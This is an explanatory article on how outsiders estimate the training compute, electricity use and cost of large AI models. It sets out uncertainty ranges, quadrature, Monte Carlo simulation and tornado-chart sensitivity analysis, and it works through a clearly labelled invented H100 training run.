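# Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of energy and cost estimates for AI training

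## How training compute, energy and cost are estimated

Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis are ways of examining a calculated figure whose inputs are not known exactly. Engineers, climate scientists and economists have long used both. In artificial intelligence (AI), they are relevant to training, in which a developer runs data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output improves. Training one of the largest models occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. The developer can find out how much arithmetic, electricity and money this took, but everyone else has to estimate it.

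Developers seldom publish their training compute or energy use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies' disclosures, found training compute to be among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the drop may come from the index revising its criteria for the first time. Ten of the 13 companies in the index, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

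Regulators, grid planners and forecasters all need these estimates. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above a certain amount of training computation, and it also requires providers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports. People who plan power lines and substations need to know how much power training clusters actually draw. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) gave this as the reason for their measurements in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*. Forecasters extrapolate from past training runs, whose costs are mostly estimates themselves.

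### Two routes to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, they are written in a shorthand where 5e25 means a 5 followed by 25 zeros. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) describes two widely used ways of estimating training compute.

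One starts from the architecture of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, typically a word or part of one. To process one token, a language model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes about 2 operations per parameter. The "backward pass", which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more, bringing the total to about 6 operations per parameter for each token. One of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 7.5e22 FLOP to train.

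The formula leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the model's subnetworks, only the active parameters count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8e25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06e25 from the detailed calculation. This comparison covers only one model, which Meta trained mostly on texts of moderate length, about 8,000 tokens. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

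The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and the 3,600 converts hours to seconds because manufacturers state peak speed in operations per second. Utilization is the share of that peak speed that training achieves. It is always well below 1 because chips sit idle while data moves through memory or an earlier step finishes. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) and an assumed utilization of 50%, the result is about 6.5e23 FLOP.

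Peak speed is easy to get wrong, even though anyone can look it up. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format in training, but a footnote says the speed is half as high "without sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that speeds up the chip when half of the parameters in each small block are zero. The Commission's figure of 989 TFLOP/s is the halved one. Someone who uses the larger figure without adjusting utilization will double the estimate of computation done per hour of training. The number format also matters, because the peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic is twice that for 16-bit.

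Which method an outsider can use depends on what the developer has disclosed or what has leaked. Parameter and token counts are often trade secrets. Cluster size and run length are harder to hide, but an outsider who relies on them has to guess utilization. The two methods give similar answers when all the information is available, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the results differed by at most a factor of two even when the estimators had to guess some inputs.

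Both formulas also require a decision about which computation to count. For models subject to the strictest obligations, the Commission wants a cumulative figure that includes, for example, generating non-public synthetic training data, but excludes experiments that yielded only insights for the researchers. A cost estimate may need to include those experiments too. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run. Two estimates for the same model can therefore differ without either being wrong, so it helps to check what each one counts before attributing the difference to uncertainty.

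### From compute to electricity

Turned round, the hardware formula gives the chip time that a known amount of compute requires. Multiplying by power gives energy:

energy = compute / (peak speed × utilization) × average power per chip × PUE

The fraction is in chip-seconds, so dividing it by 3,600 gives chip-hours. If the developer has published the chip-hours, the fraction is unnecessary, and the energy estimate does not depend on peak speed or utilization.

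Average power per chip must include a share of the power used by the rest of the server. An H100 server holds eight of the chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. Manufacturers publish a rated power (TDP, for thermal design power), the maximum sustained power for which they design a chip or server. It is up to 700 watts for the H100 itself and 10.2 kW for the eight-chip server, or 1.275 kW per chip. Many estimators multiply chip-hours by rated power because they have no better figure months after training. This overestimates energy use if servers run below their rated power, and Newkirk and colleagues found that even demanding training jobs drew on average no more than 76% of it.

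Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. The part above 1.0 goes to cooling and to losses in power distribution. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment because the meter measures their electricity use together with that of the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and computing clusters, cites a United States government-sponsored survey in which the average PUE was 1.14 for specialised AI data centers in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centers in the country.

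The technical sections base their calculations on one invented training run, called the example run. It uses 5e25 FLOP, somewhat more than Llama 3.1 405B used and enough to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. It runs on H100s rather than newer chips because there are published measurements of the power a whole H100 server draws during training. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports such measurements, as does later work by Newkirk and colleagues. An estimate for a newer chip would have to rely more on the manufacturer's power rating.

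| Quantity | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5e25 FLOP | chosen for the example |
| Peak speed | 989 TFLOP/s | NVIDIA data sheet, 16-bit, without sparsity |
| Utilization | 0.40 | middle of the range in Erben and colleagues |
| Average power per chip | 0.97 kW | 76% of 10.2 kW, divided by 8 |
| PUE | 1.14 | AI data centers in 2023, from Epoch AI |

At 40% of its peak, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations per second, so 5e25 operations take 1.26e11 chip-seconds, or about 35 million chip-hours. At 0.97 kW per chip, the servers consume 34 GWh (a gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours). Multiplying by 1.14 for cooling and losses brings the total to about 39 GWh. On 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the run would last 89 days and draw about 18 MW on average.

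Epoch AI estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 310 GWh to train its model Grok 4, based on 246 million H100-hours. It multiplied the chip's rated 700 watts by 2.03 to account for other hardware, assumed an average draw of three quarters of the peak, and set PUE at 1.2. The total works out to 1.26 kWh per chip-hour, compared with 1.11 in the example run, so two reasonable sets of assumptions about the same chip differ by about 14%. The chip-hour figure is probably less reliable than the energy per chip-hour, because it rests largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI notes are often vague.

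### From chip-hours to money

A training run does not use up the chips, which remain available for the next one. It uses up part of their value, because better chips keep arriving and the old ones lose worth. That part is the amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value at the pace at which the performance buyers get per dollar improves, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its price after one year. For a run much shorter than a year this gives, to a good approximation:

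cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32 + energy × electricity price

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). The value per chip again includes other hardware. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the price of a bare chip by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers, which together roughly doubles it. The formula excludes staff, training data and the data center building. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated it.

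Suppose, for illustration, that each chip in the example run, together with its share of the server and network, is worth $40,000 at the start. The 35 million chip-hours are about 4,000 chip-years, which use up about $52 million of hardware value. Electricity at $0.12 per kWh adds just under $5 million, for a total of about $56 million.

The purchase price of the hardware and the cloud rental price are also often called the training cost. The purchase price covers the whole cluster. In the example, the developer paid $655 million for 16,384 chips, nearly 13 times the value that the run used up. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimated $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for amortized hardware and energy. The purchase price is more useful for judging who can afford to enter the field, and the amortized cost for understanding the economics of a model over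 time. The cloud rental price is what the same chip-hours would cost from a cloud provider. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost $70 million. Rental is the easiest of these to calculate because it needs only one price and the chip-hours, but for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, it was on average about twice the amortized cost. They expected it to overstate the cost, because leading developers mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

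The gap is not constant, however. For Grok 4, Epoch AI calculated the cost from rental prices and again from depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. This agreement is reassuring about the prices but is no evidence about the chip-hours, because both calculations multiply by the same 246 million chip-hours and an error in that figure would have affected both results.

### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

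So far every input has had a single value, so the estimate of 39 GWh looks more certain than it is. Utilization could easily have been 0.30 or 0.50, and the data center's efficiency may have been above or below average.

Uncertainty analysis estimates how far an estimate may be off, given how uncertain its inputs are. For the example run, the result would be a range around 39 GWh and how likely the true figure is to lie inside it. A grid planner needs this range to decide whether to rely on the 39 GWh figure. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much each uncertain input, such as utilization, server power or PUE, contributes to the width of the range. A regulator choosing which single figure to make developers disclose needs to know which input contributes most.

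The answer to the regulator depends on the output, the quantity being estimated. PUE multiplies the energy estimate, so a PUE that is 10% too low makes that estimate 10% too low. The same error changes the $56 million cost estimate by less than 1%, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Even a very uncertain input can have little effect on the output. For Grok 4, Epoch AI gave the price of electricity a 90% range of $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh, a factor of 2.5. Across that range, the cost of the example run only moves from about $55 million to $59 million.

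## Setting ranges for the inputs and computing the total uncertainty

Estimating the uncertainty in the 39 GWh figure starts with a range for each input. This is usually a 90% interval, meaning the estimator sees a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. Measurements support some of these intervals. Others are judgements by people who have studied many training runs, and these are harder to check.

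### Ranges as factors

The inputs to the energy formula multiply or divide one another, so expressing their uncertainty as a factor is convenient. A factor-of-k range is a 90% interval that runs from the central value divided by k to the central value times k. For a chip price of $30,000, a factor-of-2 range runs from $15,000 to $60,000. A range of plus or minus $30,000 would also end at $60,000, but it would start at zero.

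Calculating with a range requires a probability distribution. The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve of the normal distribution. It never produces negative values, and it makes an estimate as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. On the logarithmic scale a factor-of-k range extends ln(k) to each side, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

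sigma = ln(k) / 1.645

A factor of 3 gives a sigma of 0.67, and a factor of 1.1 gives 0.058. When sigma is this small, it nearly equals the relative standard deviation, here 5.8%.

Many sources give a low and a high value instead of a factor. The central value is then the square root of their product, and k is the square root of their ratio, high divided by low. The percentiles these values represent are worth checking because they determine the divisor. If the values are the 10th and 90th percentiles, they enclose only 80% of the probability, and the divisor is 1.282 instead of 1.645.

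### Compute and utilization

For training compute, the range depends mostly on what the developer has disclosed. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, each entry has one of three labels. "Confident" means a factor-of-3 range, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of about 31. An estimate still counts as Confident if the developer reported the chips and the training time and only utilization is missing. MedBERT, a medical language model, is labeled Likely because its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits, which could change the result by a factor of 4. GPT-4 is Speculative because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Each label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute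 estimate may be more certain than its label suggests.

When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It does this by fitting S-shaped curves that relate scores to training compute for models whose compute is public. The method works only if the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as those models do. If its developer used better training methods, the estimate would be too high.

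The compute estimate for the example run is uncertain by a factor of 3 in each direction, which gives a range of 1.7e25 to 1.5e26 FLOP. This is a favourable case, since for many leading models an outsider would have to use a factor of 10 or more.

Utilization has a narrower range. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs on many chips, while Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%. A factor of 1.5 around the example run's 40% gives 27% to 60%, which covers all of Epoch AI's range and most of the wider one.

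These figures come mostly from pre-training (the stage in which a language model learns to predict text) on chips without export restrictions. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used lower values for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.15 and 0.35. The values are lower because the paper assumed H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. The equivalent 90% interval runs from 0.23 divided by about 1.7 to 0.23 multiplied by about 1.7.

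They assumed still lower utilization for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because generating the attempts uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Their article is inconsistent about how low utilization falls, giving a range of 0.05 to 0.20 in the main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix. The lower utilization could matter for recent models. If a tenth of the example run's operations took place at 10% utilization and the rest at 40%, the run would need 30% more chip-hours than at 40% throughout. An estimator who knows that a model went through a lot of reinforcement learning should therefore lower the central value for utilization as well as widen the range.

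### Server power

The best evidence on power comes from Newkirk and colleagues, who combined two sets of measurements on servers with eight H100s. In the first set, a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State trained image classifiers and a 13-billion-parameter Llama language model, with power recorded every five minutes. The company Sustainable Metal Cloud had submitted the second set to MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training. It covers jobs that ran on 1 to 64 servers, with power recorded about every two seconds. Together, the two sets cover nine training jobs and almost 117,000 readings.

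The Brookhaven language model job had the highest average power, 7.79 kW, or 76% of the 10.2 kW rating. A job on 64 servers, which trained a model the size of GPT-3, averaged 7.67 kW per server. The image classifiers drew less, between 4.6 and 6.8 kW. A stress test that kept all the processors at full load reached only 8.4 kW, and the idle server drew 1.8 kW.

From these data Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula for a server's average power:

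power = idle power + b × log(x) / (a + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations that each server performs in one training step. Power starts near the idle level and rises more and more slowly as x grows. For language models, idle power is 1.86 kW, b is 6.89 kW and a is 5.11. In the Brookhaven language model job, x was about 6e18 (base-10 logarithm 18.8), so the formula gives 7.3 kW, about 6% below the measured average.

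They then compared three ways of estimating each job's energy. The fitted formula was off by 11.5% on average. Multiplying the chips' rated power by the running time was off by 27%, and using the server's rated power instead was off by 37%. The chip rating tends to give too low an estimate because eight chips at 700 watts make 5.6 kW, which leaves out the rest of the server. The server rating tends to give too high an estimate because it is 10.2 kW, more than any of the jobs drew. A chart in the same paper that also includes jobs outside the fitting data gives errors of 22% and 42% for the two ratings, so the size of the errors probably depends on the choice of jobs.

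The formula's error was smaller on four further jobs, at about 5%, than on the jobs used to fit it. Newkirk and colleagues attribute this to the further jobs keeping the hardware busier. They had removed one Brookhaven job from the fit because its chips spent much of their time waiting for memory. The formula therefore suits well-optimised training and would overestimate the power of a badly configured job.

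They calculated that 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use 49 GWh at the formula's 7.3 kW per server, or 68 GWh at the server rating. Both totals include a PUE of 1.1 and another 10% for power conversion losses. PUE normally covers those losses, so both totals may be somewhat high, but the ratio between them is unaffected.

None of the measured jobs used more than 512 chips or lasted much longer than a day. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that clusters with tens of thousands of chips may behave differently. A run of several months also has interruptions and restarts, during which the servers draw less power.

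The example run uses an uncertainty factor of 1.25 for power, which gives a range of 0.78 to 1.21 kW per chip. The central value of 0.97 kW corresponds to the highest average that Newkirk and colleagues measured, while their formula would give 0.91 kW. One reason not to use a lower value is that large clusters have network switches and storage outside the servers, which the rating of a single server omits. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 covers this equipment with a multiplier of 2.03, whereas the server alone would justify 1.82. That estimate works out to 1.07 kW per chip before PUE.

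An estimator who has only a power rating for a newer chip can assume the same ratio of actual to rated power, but the ratio varies between chip families. Cottier and colleagues assumed 75% for graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and 43% for Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A factor of 1.25 is therefore probably too narrow for a chip without published measurements.

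### Data center overhead

PUE varies less than the other inputs to the energy formula. For models from 2025, Epoch AI uses 1.08, based on figures Google has disclosed for its data centers, though it used 1.2 in its estimate for Grok 4. Cottier and colleagues assumed 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else. Dividing and multiplying 1.14, the average for AI data centers in 2023, by 1.1 gives a range of 1.04 to 1.25, which covers all of these values.

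The lognormal distribution does not quite fit PUE, which cannot be less than 1. With a factor of 1.1, about 1% of the probability falls below that limit, but this hardly affects the energy total. In a study of cooling, where the part above 1 is what matters, it would be better to give that part its own distribution.

### Chip price, depreciation and electricity price

A cost estimate needs further inputs, starting with the price of the hardware. NVIDIA does not publish prices for its main AI chips, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data on AI chip sales, combines this revenue with press reports, analysts' estimates and statements by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It gives ranges for the average selling prices of chips including the GB200 and GB300, which belong to the generation after the H100.

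| Chip | Price range | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 1.14 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1.17 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.13 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 1.14 |

The ranges are partly guesswork. For the GB200, Epoch AI started from $35,000 to $40,000 and widened this range in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The evidence for the H100 and H200 is also inconsistent. Huang said NVIDIA had sold 4 million of them outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's breakdown of the revenue suggests about $126 billion, which would bring the average closer to $30,000.

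Cottier and colleagues used a much wider range for GPU prices, a factor of 2, partly because the price that one developer paid is harder to estimate than an average over all buyers. A developer also needs more than bare chips. Cottier and colleagues gave the ratio of server price to chip price a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.1, although the three ratios they could calculate lay between 1.54 and 1.69. Large buyers often negotiate discounts, and Epoch AI subtracts 15% for these in *Estimation*, the page about its database of computing clusters. Applying the usual server and network multipliers and then this discount to $25,600, the middle of the 2025 range for the H100, gives about $44,000 per chip, which is close to the example run's $40,000.

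TPU prices are more uncertain because Google does not sell the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to manufacture and what a GPU of equal performance would have cost to buy. The estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100 for the fourth-generation TPU. They took the geometric mean, about $5,200, and treated TPU prices as accurate within a factor of 4.

Depreciation, the rate at which hardware loses value, is uncertain too. The central rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of 0.10 to 0.18. When Cottier and colleagues recalculated their costs, the lower rate reduced them by 15% on average and the higher rate increased them by 10%. These changes are small because depreciation has two effects that partly offset each other. With faster depreciation, a chip loses a larger share of its value during the run, but an older chip is also worth less when the run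 begins. Only the first effect applies in the example run, because the $40,000 is already the value at the start. The same interval therefore changes the hardware cost by 29% in either direction, from $52 million to as little as $37 million or as much as $67 million.

A more recent comparison supports the upper part of the interval. Epoch AI found that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, an NVIDIA chip from 2016. This is an improvement of about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year over roughly nine years, although the result depends heavily on which two chips are compared.

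Accountants often spread the purchase price evenly over a chip's useful life instead. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that developers replace their chips after two years. In its chip sales data, Epoch AI considers three to six years likely. If the chips in the example run were new, the hardware cost would be $80 million with a two-year life, $53 million with three years and $27 million with six. The choice of method can therefore change the cost estimate more than uncertainty about the rate within one method.

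Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 uses a range of about a factor of 1.6 for the price of electricity, but, as the example run showed, this price barely affects the cost. Estimates based on rental prices avoid most of these inputs and need a range for the rental price instead. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, while Denain and Wu used $1.50 to $3.00 for H800s. Epoch AI's range seems too narrow for an outsider who has not seen the contract. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that actual prices could be substantially lower than the public ones.

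### Compute spent on experiments

To account for experiments and failed attempts, Cottier and colleagues took total compute to be 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on a few cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 add at least 14% to the compute of its main run. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, about 63% of the compute went into smaller models. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

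More recent figures are higher. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, and for OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate for 2024. Final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Total spending was therefore about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, which is above Cottier and colleagues' entire range.

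The two sets of figures measure different things, however. A company's total includes basic research and unreleased models, which Cottier and colleagues would not have attributed to a particular model. Denain and Wu also compare spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Still, all the cases behind the older range date from 2022 or earlier, so its upper end may be too low for current models. The example covers only the final training run, so it needs no range for experiments.

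### Combining the ranges

In the energy formula the inputs multiply or divide one another, so their logarithms add or subtract. If the inputs are independent, the variances of the logarithms (the squares of their sigmas) add up whether an input multiplies or divides. The factor for the total is then:

ln(k total) = √( ln(k₁)² + ln(k₂)² + … )

The 1.645 cancels because it appears in every term. Taking the square root of a sum of squares is called adding in quadrature.

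| Input | Central value | Factor | Range | ln(k)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5e25 FLOP | 3 | 1.7e25–1.5e26 FLOP | 1.207 |
| Utilization | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.164 |
| Power per chip | 0.97 kW | 1.25 | 0.78–1.21 kW | 0.050 |
| PUE | 1.14 | 1.1 | 1.04–1.25 | 0.009 |

The last column sums to 1.430, and the square root of that sum is 1.196, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3. The 90% interval for the energy of the example run is therefore about 12 to 128 GWh. If the developer published its training compute, only the other three inputs would be uncertain, so the factor would fall to 1.6 and the interval would narrow to about 24 to 62 GWh. These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Correlation between them can make the interval wider or narrower.

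The total is only slightly more uncertain than compute alone, because squaring the uncertainties before adding them gives most of the weight to the largest. If the uncertainty factor for compute were 10, the factor for the total would be 10.5, and if it were 31, the total's would be 32. Including experiments, with the range from Cottier and colleagues, would raise the central estimate to 85 GWh but the total's uncertainty factor only to 3.8.

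A common shortcut is to set every input to its worst value at once. Here this gives a factor of 6.2 and a range of 6 to 240 GWh. This range is too wide for a 90% interval because all four inputs are unlikely to be at the unfavourable ends of their ranges together. Under the same assumptions, it contains the true value with a probability of about 99%.

Textbooks usually present quadrature with relative errors in per cent rather than logarithms. For small errors, the two versions give nearly the same result: a 25% error in power and a 10% error in PUE combine to 27% in the percentage version and a factor of 1.27 in the logarithmic version. For large errors, the percentage version can produce a range that includes negative energy use. Treating a factor of 3 as a 200% error and combining it with the other inputs gives plus or minus 208%, which puts the lower end of the range at minus 42 GWh.

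The logarithmic version is exact only for a product of independent lognormal inputs. Amortized cost doesn't meet this condition, because it is a sum of hardware and electricity costs that both depend on the same chip-hours. Depreciation can also enter a formula in two places, and some inputs have hard limits or are not lognormal. Simulation is safer in these cases.

### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces the algebra with repeated random sampling. The computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, puts the values into the formula and records the result. One draw for the example run might have 8e25 FLOP, a utilization of 0.35, 0.90 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, which gives 69 GWh. After thousands of draws, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 90% interval. For the four energy inputs, the simulation would converge on the same 12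 to 128 GWh as the hand calculation, since the formula is a pure product. The upper end would vary between simulations by about 5% with 1,000 draws and by less than 1% with 50,000, the number Denain and Wu used.

A planner can also read other quantities from the full distribution of results. The chance that the example run used more than 100 GWh is about 10%. The mean is about 51 GWh, well above the median of 39 GWh, because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. Adding up the central estimates for many such runs would therefore underestimate their expected total electricity use, which is the sum of the means.

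Cottier and colleagues used simulation to estimate the uncertainty in their cost estimates. They drew utilization and the depreciation rate from normal distributions and most other inputs from lognormal ones. They then put the draws through the cost formulas and divided the results by their median, so that the resulting uncertainty interval would apply to any model in their dataset.

| Cost | 90% interval, GPUs | 90% interval, TPUs |
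|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the hardware | 0.5 to 2 times the estimate | 0.2 to 4 times |
| Amortized hardware and energy | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

The true cost behind the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. The purchase cost is less uncertain because it depends on the number of chips and their price. The amortized cost also requires an estimate of chip-hours, which Cottier and colleagues considered accurate to within a factor of 3.

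A hand calculation comes close to these results. For GPUs, a factor of 3 for chip-hours and a factor of 2 for the chip price combine to √(1.207 + 0.480) = 1.30 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3.7. The interval is therefore 0.27 to 3.7 times the estimate, compared with 0.3 to 4 in the simulation. Adding factors of 1.27 for the server multiplier and about 1.3 for depreciation raises the total only to 3.8. For TPUs, factors of 3 and 4 combine to 5.9, somewhat more than the published 5, though rounding in the published factors could account for much of the gap.

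## Ranking inputs by changing one at a time

The 90% interval for the example run's energy use, 12 to 128 GWh, combines the uncertainty of four inputs. An estimator who wants to narrow it needs to know which input to research first. The simplest way to find out is one-at-a-time analysis, which changes one input while holding the others at their central values.

### The tornado chart

The estimator first calculates the output with every input at its central value, which gives 39 GWh for the example run. They then recalculate with one input at the low end of its range and again with it at the high end, and return it to its central value before changing the next. Four inputs require nine calculations. A tornado chart, named for its funnel shape, shows each pair of results as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top.

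| Input | Range | Energy | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.7e25–1.5e26 FLOP | 13–116 GWh | 9.0 |
| Utilization | 0.27–0.60 | 26–58 GWh | 2.3 |
| Power per chip | 0.78–1.21 kW | 31–48 GWh | 1.6 |
| PUE | 1.04–1.25 | 35–43 GWh | 1.2 |

Utilization is the only input that lowers the energy estimate when it rises, so its low end gives the high result. Compute has by far the longest bar, which extends 26 GWh below the central estimate and 78 GWh above it on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale all four bars are symmetrical, because each input's low and high values are its central value divided and multiplied by the same factor.

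The ends of the longest bar understate the output's range because they reflect uncertainty in only one input, although some researchers use them as the range. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found one-at-a-time uncertainty analyses in 7% of them. For the example run, this shortcut gives 13 to 116 GWh, which would contain the true value with a probability of 87% instead of 90%. The error is small because compute contributes most of the uncertainty. With four inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 2, the 90% interval extends a factor of 4 in each direction, while the shortcut would extend only a factor of 2 and contain the true value 59% of the time.

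### Elasticity and swing

The length of a bar, called the swing, depends on how strongly the output responds to the input and how wide the input's range is. Elasticity measures only the response, as the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input.

In the energy formula, compute, power and PUE each have an elasticity of 1 and utilization has an elasticity of minus 1, because the formula only multiplies and divides them. A 1% error in PUE therefore changes the energy estimate as much as a 1% error in compute, and the bars differ in length only because the ranges differ in width. The ranking is only as reliable as those ranges, and the range for compute is largely a judgement. If better evidence reduced compute's uncertainty factor from 3 to less than 1.5, utilization would rank first.

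A tornado chart that moves every input by the same percentage would therefore be useless for ranking the inputs here, because changing any of them by 10% in either direction gives the same range of about 35 to 43 GWh. Saltelli and colleagues describe the tornado plots common in medicine as varying each assumption by a fixed amount. The ranges should also run between the same percentiles for every input, since using an 80% interval for one input and 90% intervals for the others makes that input's bar too short.

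Elasticity is useful when a central value changes, while swing is more useful for deciding what to research. For example, the formula fitted to the H100 measurements gives 0.91 kW per chip instead of 0.97, about 6% less, so using it would lower the energy estimate by 6%, to 36 GWh. A spider chart has one line per input, with the percentage change in the input on the horizontal axis and the output on the vertical axis. The steeper the line at the centre, the larger the input's elasticity. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research that values the freedom to postpone or change an investment, found spider charts in 20% of papers and tornado charts in 16%.

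### Elasticities in a sum

Amortized cost is the sum of hardware and electricity costs, so the elasticities are no longer all 1 or minus 1. The elasticity of the total with respect to the electricity price is electricity's share of the total. Cottier and colleagues found that energy averaged 9% of amortized hardware and energy cost. At that share, raising the electricity price by 1% would raise the total by 0.09%, and doubling the price would add about 9%. In the example run the share is 8%, but it would be 13% at $0.20 per kWh.

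The same reasoning applies to the chip price, but the estimator has to decide whether the other hardware costs stay fixed. In the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, bare chips made up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the server 29% and the network between servers 17%. If the other costs stay fixed, doubling the chip price adds 44% to the total. But Cottier and colleagues usually calculate the server and network costs as multiples of the chip price, so doubling it doubles all the hardware costs and adds about 90%. An estimator who is unsure what the developer paid for its chips needs the 90% figure if a higher chip price would imply a higher price for the whole cluster.

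A tornado chart for the cost of the example run looks quite different from the one for energy. It uses a factor-of-2 range for the value per chip, as Cottier and colleagues did for GPU prices.

| Input | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | factor of 3 | $19–169 million |
| Value per chip | factor of 2 | $30–108 million |
| Utilization | factor of 1.5 | $38–85 million |
| Depreciation | 0.10–0.18 orders of magnitude a year | $42–71 million |
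| Electricity price | $0.08–0.20 per kWh | $55–59 million |

Power per chip ranks third for energy but changes the cost by only about $1 million in either direction, and PUE changes it by less than $0.5 million. For a run on Google's TPUs, the chip price, which is uncertain by a factor of 4, could affect the cost more than compute does.

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ranking of inputs can depend on the output. The study estimated the worldwide footprint of text-to-video services, including model training. It varied nine inputs one at a time, drawing 10,000 random values for each, and recorded the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each of five outputs.

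| Output | Input with the largest spread | Spread from that input | Spread from number of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | PUE | 417 GWh | 160 GWh |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | carbon intensity of the grid | 341 kt | 27 kt |
| Water | energy per training run | 185 million litres | 77 million litres |
| Chips required | energy per training run | 42,000 | 16,000 |
| Minerals used to make hardware | lifespan of the chips | 794 kg antimony equivalent | 180 kg |

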